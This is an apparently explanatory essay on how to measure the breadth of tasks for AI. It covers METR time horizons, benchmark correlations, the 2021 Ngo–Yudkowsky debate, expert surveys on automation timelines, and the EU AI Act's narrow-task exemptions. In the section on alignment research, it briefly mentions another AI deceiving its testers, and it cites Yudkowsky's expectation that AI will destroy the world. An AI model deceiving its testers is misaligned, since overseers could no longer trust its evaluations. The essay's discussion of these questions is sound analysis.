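The ranks below are rough judgements, where 1 is the narrowest task. Transcription has the 10 per cent tolerance, and the reference solver for novelty knows everything published by the end of 2025. For comparison, the last row ranks the tasks by time limit.

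| Measure | Transcription | Driving | Riemann hypothesis | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of situation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Length of the shortest solution | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Abilities at level 3 or more | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 3 | 4 |
| Share that is new | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least general solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *Time allowed* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The proof ranks lowest on number of situations because there is only one statement to prove. It also ranks lowest on length, since the compact Lean proof has about 76,000 lines and the task supplies the published mathematics. A speech recogniser that has learned how thousands of words sound is probably larger, and a driving system larger still.

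The proof moves from first to third when we list abilities. A finished proof is fairly short, but the profile covers what it takes to find one, including four abilities at a level few people reach. Transcription and driving tie because neither requires an ability that most adults lack. Under a stricter tolerance, where only 0.1 per cent of words may be wrong, transcription requires four abilities at level 3 or more and ranks above driving. If we use the effective number of abilities instead, driving ranks above even alignment research, because it uses many ordinary abilities in similar amounts.

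Ranking the tasks by novelty moves driving above transcription, because what the solver has learned elsewhere is wrong for a few unusual kilometres of driving. The proof stays third because nobody had published its final argument by the cut-off date.

Ranking the tasks by their least general solver gives the same order, but the proof's rank is the least certain in the table because it is based on the solver that happened to succeed first. If somebody builds a prover that finds the same proof and can do little else, the proof could drop to the bottom.

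Time puts the proof above alignment research, only because the task allows ten years for the one and several for the other.

Some comparisons don't require a choice of measure. Alignment research ranks broadest on all five measures, and transcription at this tolerance never ranks above driving. Only the proof's rank relative to transcription and driving depends on the measure.

### Duration as a substitute for breadth

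People often measure duration instead of breadth, since a task that takes a month seems to need more all-round competence than one that takes a minute. The best-known measurements of duration come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

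METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to that model's results. The chance is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. If $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model would complete 73 per cent of 16-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 256-minute ones. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, and the time the AI spends working is usually several times shorter.

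GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

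Time horizons measure agents. People use one part of the measurement, the time each task takes a human, as a proxy for breadth, but it leaves out a great deal. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently differ in other ways that affect whether a model succeeds.

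Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with duration. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steeply. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in duration.

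METR excludes one kind of long but narrow task. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. But a task that people can't divide among themselves may still be narrow. Suppose a clerk calculates a comet's path by hand, one day at a time. Each position depends on the one before, so a second clerk can't start halfway. The work may take a year, but all of it is the same arithmetic.

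METR also rated many of its tasks for *messiness*, using 16 yes-or-no properties. These include whether the environment changes while the solver works, whether some mistakes are irreversible, and whether the situation is new. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than eight. AI models did worse on the messier tasks. Several of the properties are close to what people mean by breadth, so messiness is probably a better proxy for breadth than duration is. It is still imperfect, because a task can be messier without being broader. For example, if a lock jams permanently after one wrong code, mistakes are irreversible, but opening the lock is no broader a task.

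The horizon also depends on the field. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but only about two minutes on operating a computer this way. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A week-long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a two-hour task in another field.

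The gap is also large between tasks that a program can mark and tasks that need judgement. METR's November update asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

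*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam had to estimate some horizons from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

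### Does success on one task carry over to others?

Most evidence on carry-over comes from giving many AI models the same benchmarks and correlating their scores. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 12 benchmarks across 96 configurations of recent models and found that every pair correlated positively, with an average of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in scores.

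*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of advanced general knowledge. But some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models, so a single low figure is weak evidence.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme explanations that researchers can test against benchmark scores. The first is that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability, which the strong correlations between scores rule out. The second is that a single ability lies behind every score. The correlations fit this explanation much better, but they don't show that the tasks themselves are broad.

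Suppose several companies each sell a box containing a chess program and a translation program that share no code. Richer companies can afford to improve both programs, so the boxes that play the best chess also translate the best. The two scores have a correlation close to 1 across companies, but improving a box's chess doesn't improve its translation, and both tasks may be narrow.

AI models resemble these boxes in that developers improve them on many tasks at once, with more computing power and data and better training methods. Kearns found that the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. Developers rarely publish the size of recent models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variation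 from 74.5 to about 60 per cent.

A lot of correlation remains after either adjustment. Some of it may arise because one skill helps another, and some may come from training methods shared by models of the same size or date. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers concentrate their training and a computer can check the answers. Scores in two such fields could rise together even if neither skill helps the other.

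Predictions give slightly different results from correlations. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. Zhu tried to predict a model's score on each of these four from its scores on the other 11. Using three factors instead of one reduced the error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores' variance is 1. The improvement is small and disappeared with another family of statistical methods, but it suggests that a single number leaves out some information.

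A single overall score can hide differences between domains. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) to put many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. *OmniaBench* (2026), which tests agents on 1,431 tasks in 354 domains, also finds clear differences between domains and between abilities.

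An experiment can separate carry-over from common training. Researchers would train a model on one task, keep everything else the same, and see which other scores rise. Even a large rise would show only that learning carries over in this particular model. Deep Blue got better at chess for years without getting better at anything else, so we can't use a correlation across general models to determine whether a task requires a general model.

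### How to choose and report a measure

Start by writing the task down, including its standard of success and its limits. Then choose the measure that fits the question.

| Question | Measure | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could a specialised system do this? | Least general solver | The narrowest solver known to meet the standard |
| How many cases should we test before relying on a system? | Kinds of situation | The count, with rare cases in full if no failure is acceptable |
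| Is a particular AI model likely to succeed? | Ability profile | The level of each ability |
| Will a system cope when conditions change? | Novelty | The missing share and length, and the reference solver |
| How much must a solver store or learn? | Solution length | The shortest known solution, as an upper bound |
| How much human work would this replace? | Duration | Working time, without calling it breadth |

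The next step is to check whether the choice of measure matters. If one task ranks at least as high as another on every measure, it is safe to call it broader. If the measures disagree, it is best to report all of them. Similarly, if a different cut-off or a coarser list of abilities reverses the ranking of two tasks' ability profiles, it is best to give the levels themselves, since any single number would depend on a choice readers can't see.

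It also helps to measure breadth separately from how much a system does without human help. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that operate a computer. One scale has five levels of independence, from carrying out single clicks to anticipating what the user wants. The other records whether an agent can handle one scenario (such as managing a calendar), several within a domain, or most of six domains. The paper's example of changing the desktop wallpaper every day can be done at any level of independence, and it is a narrow task at all of them.

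The statement of uncertainty should cover both the measurement and the choices behind it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Comparisons made with one method can therefore be more reliable than the individual figures, and this probably applies to breadth too.

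For the least general solver, an interval around a best guess would be misleading, because the evidence for the upper and lower bounds is so different. It is better to state each bound separately, and to say so if there is no lower bound.

For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a report along these lines might read:

The task covers one situation. It requires four abilities at level 3 or more on a list of nine, or perhaps one or two on a coarser list. Judging by line counts, roughly 7 per cent of the solution would be new to a solver with the mathematics published by the end of 2025. The shortest known proof is about 76,000 lines of code, given Lean's library. The narrowest known solver is Claude working with a mathematician. There is no known lower bound on the generality required to solve the task within ten years.

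## Why people disagree about whether a task is narrow

When nobody has shown how general a solver must be, people have to judge a task's breadth themselves, and informed people often reach opposite conclusions. Several of these arguments were in writing, so we can see what each side meant by the task.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorems and nanomachines

In September 2021, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how general an AI would have to be to do important intellectual work. Ngo's written case, which they published with their comments, starts with tasks that needed far less generality than people had expected. Solving chess took only a program that is useless for almost anything else. Go took a more flexible learning algorithm, but the resulting programs were nowhere near able to do anything else. Ngo makes the same point about the video games StarCraft and Dota,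 and about protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He expected the trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science.

In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo explained that a system can succeed in a narrow domain by memorising many rules of thumb. He said memorising isn't enough if the work goes on for months, the environments vary widely, or there is little data to learn from.

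Yudkowsky agreed about some mathematics. He thought an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before AI destroyed the world, as he expects it to. But he replied that designing molecular machines that protein-based factories could build was a different order of problem.

In a conversation with Ngo earlier that month, Yudkowsky suggested that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, by memorising a huge number of proof patterns and searching very deeply. He saw three obstacles to doing science this way. A program can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge scientific results. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world, and they often have to design experiments to distinguish between them.

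Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a scientist needs much less ability to influence the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of modelling matters less than what a solver needs to do any at all. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million.

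Part of this disagreement is about how to measure breadth. In an ability profile, Ngo would look at the level of each ability, and Yudkowsky would look at which abilities the task needs at all. A task that needs a little of everything is narrow by Ngo's standard and broad by Yudkowsky's.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles

The proof of November 2026 is consistent with what both men said about mathematics. But Claude, which found it with a mathematician's help, is a general-purpose model, so the proof doesn't belong on Ngo's list of successes by narrow systems. It also doesn't show that Ngo was wrong, because a specialised prover might still be enough.

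The proof is also weak evidence about nanomachinery, because it needed no experiments or hypotheses about the physical world, and a computer could check every step. Ngo and Yudkowsky could have the same argument about science today.

### Is alignment research a narrow task?

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) proposed building AI systems that would eventually do most alignment research. According to the proposal, this requires only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, which should be easier to align than general-purpose systems. Training text already gives language models a lot of information about human values, and many research tasks are essentially writing or coding. People would mostly review the results, which OpenAI believed was much easier than producing them.

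*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a critical forum post, calls this implausible. It argues that research is widely thought to need general reasoning, and that people have described much easier problems as "AGI-complete" (roughly the same as AI-complete, with AGI standing for artificial general intelligence). When a reader asked for examples, the suggestions included full self-driving, detecting objects in images, and robots that work with people. These examples don't help the argument much, since specialised programs have detected objects in images for years.

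Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also disagreed with OpenAI's approach, according to *A challenge for AGI organizations*, though they praised the company for publishing a plan. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo treated alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky rejected this description, agreeing only that alignment involves some science, and thought solving alignment was very different from producing machine-checkable proofs.

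OpenAI and its critics contradict each other less than they seem to. "Narrower" here means narrower than general-purpose systems and systems much smarter than humans. A system that understands human values, writes advanced machine-learning code and notices when another AI is deceiving its testers could be narrower than a general-purpose system and still be broader than almost any specialist. The two sides do disagree about which domains are "relevant", and neither listed them.

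OpenAI also conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. If so, whether anyone called them narrow would matter little for safety.

### A book and a drive

The comments on the critical post contain a smaller dispute. The critic would be surprised if writing *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of highly capable AI, took less general intelligence than driving from New York to San Francisco. Another commenter replied that the book "seems like a pretty narrow task" compared with the drive. (The commenter also misstated the critic's view, so this may have been a slip, but the position is a reasonable one.)

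The critic then offered to bet that there would be no period longer than three months in which AI could make a contribution comparable to *Superintelligence* but could not make the drive. People could help with the drive only by doing things like filling the tank. The critic also said that an exceptional, well-trained chimpanzee might have a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the drive, but that no chimpanzee could produce anything comparable to the book.

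Neither argument is a good test of breadth. The bet is about which ability arrives first, and that also depends on how much companies invest in each and how much training data they have. A chimpanzee already has eyes, hands and a sense of space, so it starts with much of what the drive requires, whereas a machine's builders have to supply these. A 0.1 per cent chance of success is far below the standard for a safe journey.

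The two commenters may have been thinking of different measures. Writing a particular book is a single situation, like proving one theorem, while the drive contains many situations. But the book probably requires more abilities at a level that few people reach.

### Every task or every occupation

A survey of AI researchers shows how much the description of work can change expert judgement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore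 work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so these years are not medians. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post by a former employee of AI Impacts, the group that ran the three surveys, compares their results.

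| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date for tasks is earlier than the date for occupations. But if an occupation is a complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for tasks should be the same or later. The survey's definition of full automation even refers to an occupation as "the task".

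*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* explains that people were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the gap probably comes from the questions and their context, not from differences between the groups. Its exact size is unreliable because half the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years away, which makes 2116 an extrapolation. But the year for a 10 per cent chance also differed, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and both are well within the range people considered.

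Several explanations are possible:

- **Disruption.** Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. To explain the gap, many respondents would have to expect a disaster that delays AI by decades, and to have noticed the difference in wording.
- **Adoption.** "Full automation of labor" may sound like a description of what employers do, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.
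- **The meaning of "task".** People may think of a task as something mental, or as something small and well specified, while an occupation also includes physical work and vague responsibilities.
- **Examples.** People answering about tasks first considered four specific tasks from a list of 39. People answering about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers.

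The post's best guess is that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be. The questions also differed in another way. In the version published in 2025, Grace and colleagues say that the occupations group had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen, while the tasks group had no equivalent question. Thinking about the hardest occupation to automate just before predicting a date for all occupations could easily make that date later. Nobody has tested any of these explanations separately. The post suggests asking the same people both questions, or checking whether those who got harder example tasks gave later dates for all tasks.

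Another result suggests that respondents weren't thinking of the hardest tasks when they read "every task". The combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years, or about 2050, which is three years later than the forecast for every task. However, most people who answered one question didn't see the other, and such problems might have been beyond human workers too. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved three years after the survey.

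Experts can disagree about even a clearly named milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. They knew what the task was, so they must have disagreed about its difficulty, the breadth it required, or the pace of progress, but we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

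Other surveys define the work more carefully. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It counted only the tasks in O\*NET, the US database of occupations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by both occupations and tasks. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In results from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050.

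Because the survey used only one definition, it can't show whether the old gap has closed. A footnote also describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard for each task, but it doesn't mention occupations. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, but the results weren't out yet when its *FAQ* appeared.

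### Different tasks, standards and solvers

The surveys show that wording changes people's predictions about AI. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on judgements of breadth, so explanations of why people disagree about breadth are conjectures that we can check only against particular cases.

People sometimes disagree because they use one name for different tasks. OpenAI used "alignment research" to mean research that people would review, much of it writing or coding, while its critic used it to mean whatever it takes to solve alignment. Both are reasonable uses of the term.

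Sometimes people agree on the task but not on the standard of success. "Write *Superintelligence*" might mean writing a competent book on the same subject, or contributing something as original as Bostrom's book was in 2014. The first is far less demanding, especially now that the original is available to learn from. Written standards probably help people agree. People who rated test questions with ADeLe's rubrics agreed closely, though that study didn't compare them with people who had no rubric.

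The 2021 debate also involved different solvers. Ngo thought mathematics relied much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, since a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and consistency over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics involves many goals, because people prove small theorems on the way to larger ones. But he thought an artificial mathematician could work differently, with a pattern recogniser inside a search program like AlphaZero's.

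He was mostly concerned with what AI developers would build first, rather than what is possible in principle. The least general solver possible for a task may be very narrow, even if the first one anyone builds is very general. So one person can call the task narrow and another can call it broad without disagreeing about any fact.

Ignorance of how abilities work may also mislead people, but it isn't clear in which direction. Yudkowsky suggested that people who don't know what theorem-proving involves will imagine that the abilities it requires are more separate from others than they are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind that can hear can also see.

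People have made both mistakes. Those who expected a chess champion to need general intelligence lumped too much together. By Yudkowsky's account, the economist Robin Hanson made the opposite mistake by expecting AI to need separate training in many domains, and the language model GPT-3 then generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would. So we can't tell whether to revise someone's estimate up or down just from knowing that they don't understand the mechanisms.

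### Learning a task and performing it

Some people call a task broad because learning it tends to produce a broad system. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that drives only red cars. The patterns it learns will work almost unchanged for blue cars. Its developers can train it to refuse blue cars, but they can't easily make it excellent at driving red cars and incapable of learning to drive blue ones.

The same reasoning is less certain when tasks differ by more than a colour. Ngo imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last for hours or days. It might be very good at them but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it was never trained to remember for that long. Yudkowsky gave the counterexample of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension,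 but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed a system that could calculate 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky conceded that OpenAI's programming model Codex had shown that these two skills are quite close together. But Codex is only one learner, and it may have learned skills along with the task that the task doesn't require.

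### Calling a task narrow after a machine has done it

Another common explanation is that people call a task narrow as soon as a machine can do it. For example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any programs able to beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Davis, who quotes this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers thinking it far-fetched even in 1979, but admits that hindsight may have affected the memory.

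Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue's success was "so what?" He explains in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that the program revealed nothing about how people play chess.

People were right to lower their estimate of chess's breadth after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue was so narrow. Hofstadter's change of view was therefore reasonable, though it may look like moving the goalposts. It is a mistake to lower the estimate of a task's breadth when a general system succeeds at it, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis.

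A machine's success can also change people's opinion of machines. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, Hofstadter recalls that he once expected computers to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and that he began to reconsider when they beat Kasparov and top Go players. To measure how common either reaction is, researchers would have to ask people to rate a task's breadth before and after a machine does it. Comparing old predictions with later remarks is weaker evidence, because people tend to remember the most embarrassing predictions.

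### Spelling out the parts

A task can also look larger when somebody lists its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler measured a similar effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73 per cent. Naming the parts apparently reminded people of possibilities they had not thought of when given only the general description.

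Some disagreements about breadth may arise because people picture tasks in different amounts of detail. "Drive from New York to San Francisco" sounds like one familiar activity, but it sounds much broader if the description mentions snow, roadworks, a blocked lane, a police officer's hand signals and a petrol pump that rejects the card. "Write a book" also sounds broader if we add finding an original question, reading economics and computer science, anticipating objections and keeping 300 pages consistent. If one person has thought through the drive and another has thought through the book, each may believe that the other's task is narrower.

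Tversky and Koehler studied probabilities, however, and applying their finding to breadth is a guess. A long list of parts can correct an oversight, but it can also lead people to overestimate the whole. Listing natural causes of death moved people's estimates closer to the true figure of about 92 per cent, while listing unnatural causes raised the total estimate from 32 to 53 per cent, when the true figure was about 8. To compare two tasks fairly, it is best to describe both in the same amount of detail and then check whether each listed part requires a different ability.

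### Settling a dispute by fixing the task

Ngo proposed a good way to make these arguments more precise. He had written that AI might soon pass many versions of the Turing test while still being far from AGI. Yudkowsky replied that this could be true only of restricted versions, because an unrestricted test might include fooling a judge that is itself an AGI. Ngo then suggested specifying the competence of the judge, the competence of the people the AI has to imitate, and how long the judge prepares. He asked for the highest values at which an AI could plausibly pass before the world ended.

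Two invented settings show how much these choices matter:

| | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's competence | 50th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
| Competence of the people imitated | 50th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
| Judge's preparation | None | 100 hours |

In an easier version of the Turing test, the AI can answer a difficult question by saying that it doesn't know, but in a harder version it may have to discuss a specialist's work convincingly while the judge tries to trick it. The length of the conversation and the permitted subjects also need to be specified, since five minutes about the weather demands little even with an excellent judge. Once these details are clear, two people who seemed to disagree about whether the Turing test is narrow may find that they agree about both versions.

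The same method works for alignment research. These versions give the solver progressively more to do:

1. People supply a problem, the necessary code and a program that scores results. The solver has to raise the score.
2. People supply a problem, and specialists judge the solver's answer.
3. The solver also finds and formulates the problems, as in the reference task.
4. The solver also has to persuade companies to use its methods.

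Both sides should judge every version. OpenAI's claim that research needs only "narrower" systems is most plausible for the first version and becomes less plausible further down the list, while its critic's objection becomes more plausible. If both sides agree about each version, their disagreement was about the name, but if they still disagree about the second version, their remaining question is much smaller.

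They also need to agree on what counts as a narrow solver. For example, they could choose 20 other tasks and a fixed amount of extra training, and call a system narrow if it still fails at 18 of them after that training. A single system that meets the standard for alignment research and is narrow by this test would show that alignment research is a narrow task, but no single system could show that it is a broad one, because somebody might still build a narrower system.

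## Task breadth in laws and proposed thresholds

A *narrow exemption* is a legal or proposed rule that exempts an AI system from requirements because its task or range of tasks is narrow. Under such a rule, a disagreement about breadth is also a disagreement about who has to comply. The European Union's AI Act contains two such rules. One applies to AI models and depends on how many different tasks a model can perform. The other applies to AI systems in sensitive areas, such as schools and border control, and depends on what the system does there.

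The test for models therefore concerns the breadth of the agent, while the one for sensitive areas concerns the task. A system can be broad by the first test and narrow by the second, so a rule that exempts narrow tasks may exempt very general systems.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act covers an AI model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the company puts it on the market. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

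The article doesn't specify how wide the range must be. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, decided that it couldn't feasibly list the abilities and tasks that count, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, generate speech, or turn text into images or video.

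The number comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, according to which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute combines these two quantities. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

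The consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold at $10^{22}$, which the same model would reach after 1.7 trillion tokens. The European Commission raised it to $10^{23}$ because several of its examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. No one had found that those models were less general than they had seemed.

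Like description length, compute is limited as a measure of breadth because it is a single total, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. The list of outputs better separates broad models from narrow ones. The Commission reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. The list is in effect a very short ability profile, with language as the main item.

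Evidence about what a model can do overrides the criterion in both directions. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations specifically to transcribe speech. It isn't general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it can do competently, even though it meets the criterion by generating text and using ten times the threshold amount of training compute. The same exception covers large models that only read text aloud or only repair damaged images. A chess-playing model or a weather model of the same size doesn't meet the criterion in the first place, because it produces none of the listed outputs.

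The guidelines don't explain how to establish that a model can "only" transcribe. A very accurate speech recogniser may contain a language model that could answer general questions after an hour of extra training. The wording on how a company puts the model on the market suggests that a general model doesn't become narrow just because its developer adds a filter that refuses everything except transcription, but it doesn't specify how much retraining to allow when judging what a model can do.

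### Narrow procedural tasks in the EU

The AI Act also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Systems for these uses must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider (roughly, the company that supplies the system) exempt a system that meets any of four conditions. The first, in point (a), is that the system performs a "narrow procedural task".

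In one example from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies if it sorts school applications by the grade the child would enter, without judging whether the child is suitable. In another, a system that handles visa files qualifies if it turns scanned pages into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates, but not if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests how credible the applicant is. Scores and rankings are also likely to disqualify a system.

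These examples track how much a system influences a decision more closely than how broad its task is. A program that read one handwritten exam mark from each application and sorted the applications by that mark would have a very narrow task by any measure of breadth, but it would probably fail the test because it ranks applicants. The visa system passes, even though its task is much more varied and may include recognising birth certificates, hotel bookings and bank statements in dozens of languages.

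The European Commission says the exemption exists because a system that meets one of the conditions typically doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, and it wants authorities to interpret the conditions with that in mind. A system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, can't use the exemption, however simple its method. The word "procedural" in "narrow procedural task" therefore excludes more systems than "narrow" does.

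A related rule stops companies from dividing a decision into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose a university buys three modules: one extracts exam marks from applications, another counts sports prizes, and a third adds up the numbers and sorts the list. Together they rank applicants, so the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system, even if the provider argued that the first two only change the format of data. The rule also covers AI agents that work together through linked actions. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into something that materially influences the decision.

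These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and gave companies until 23 July to propose changes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The software company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

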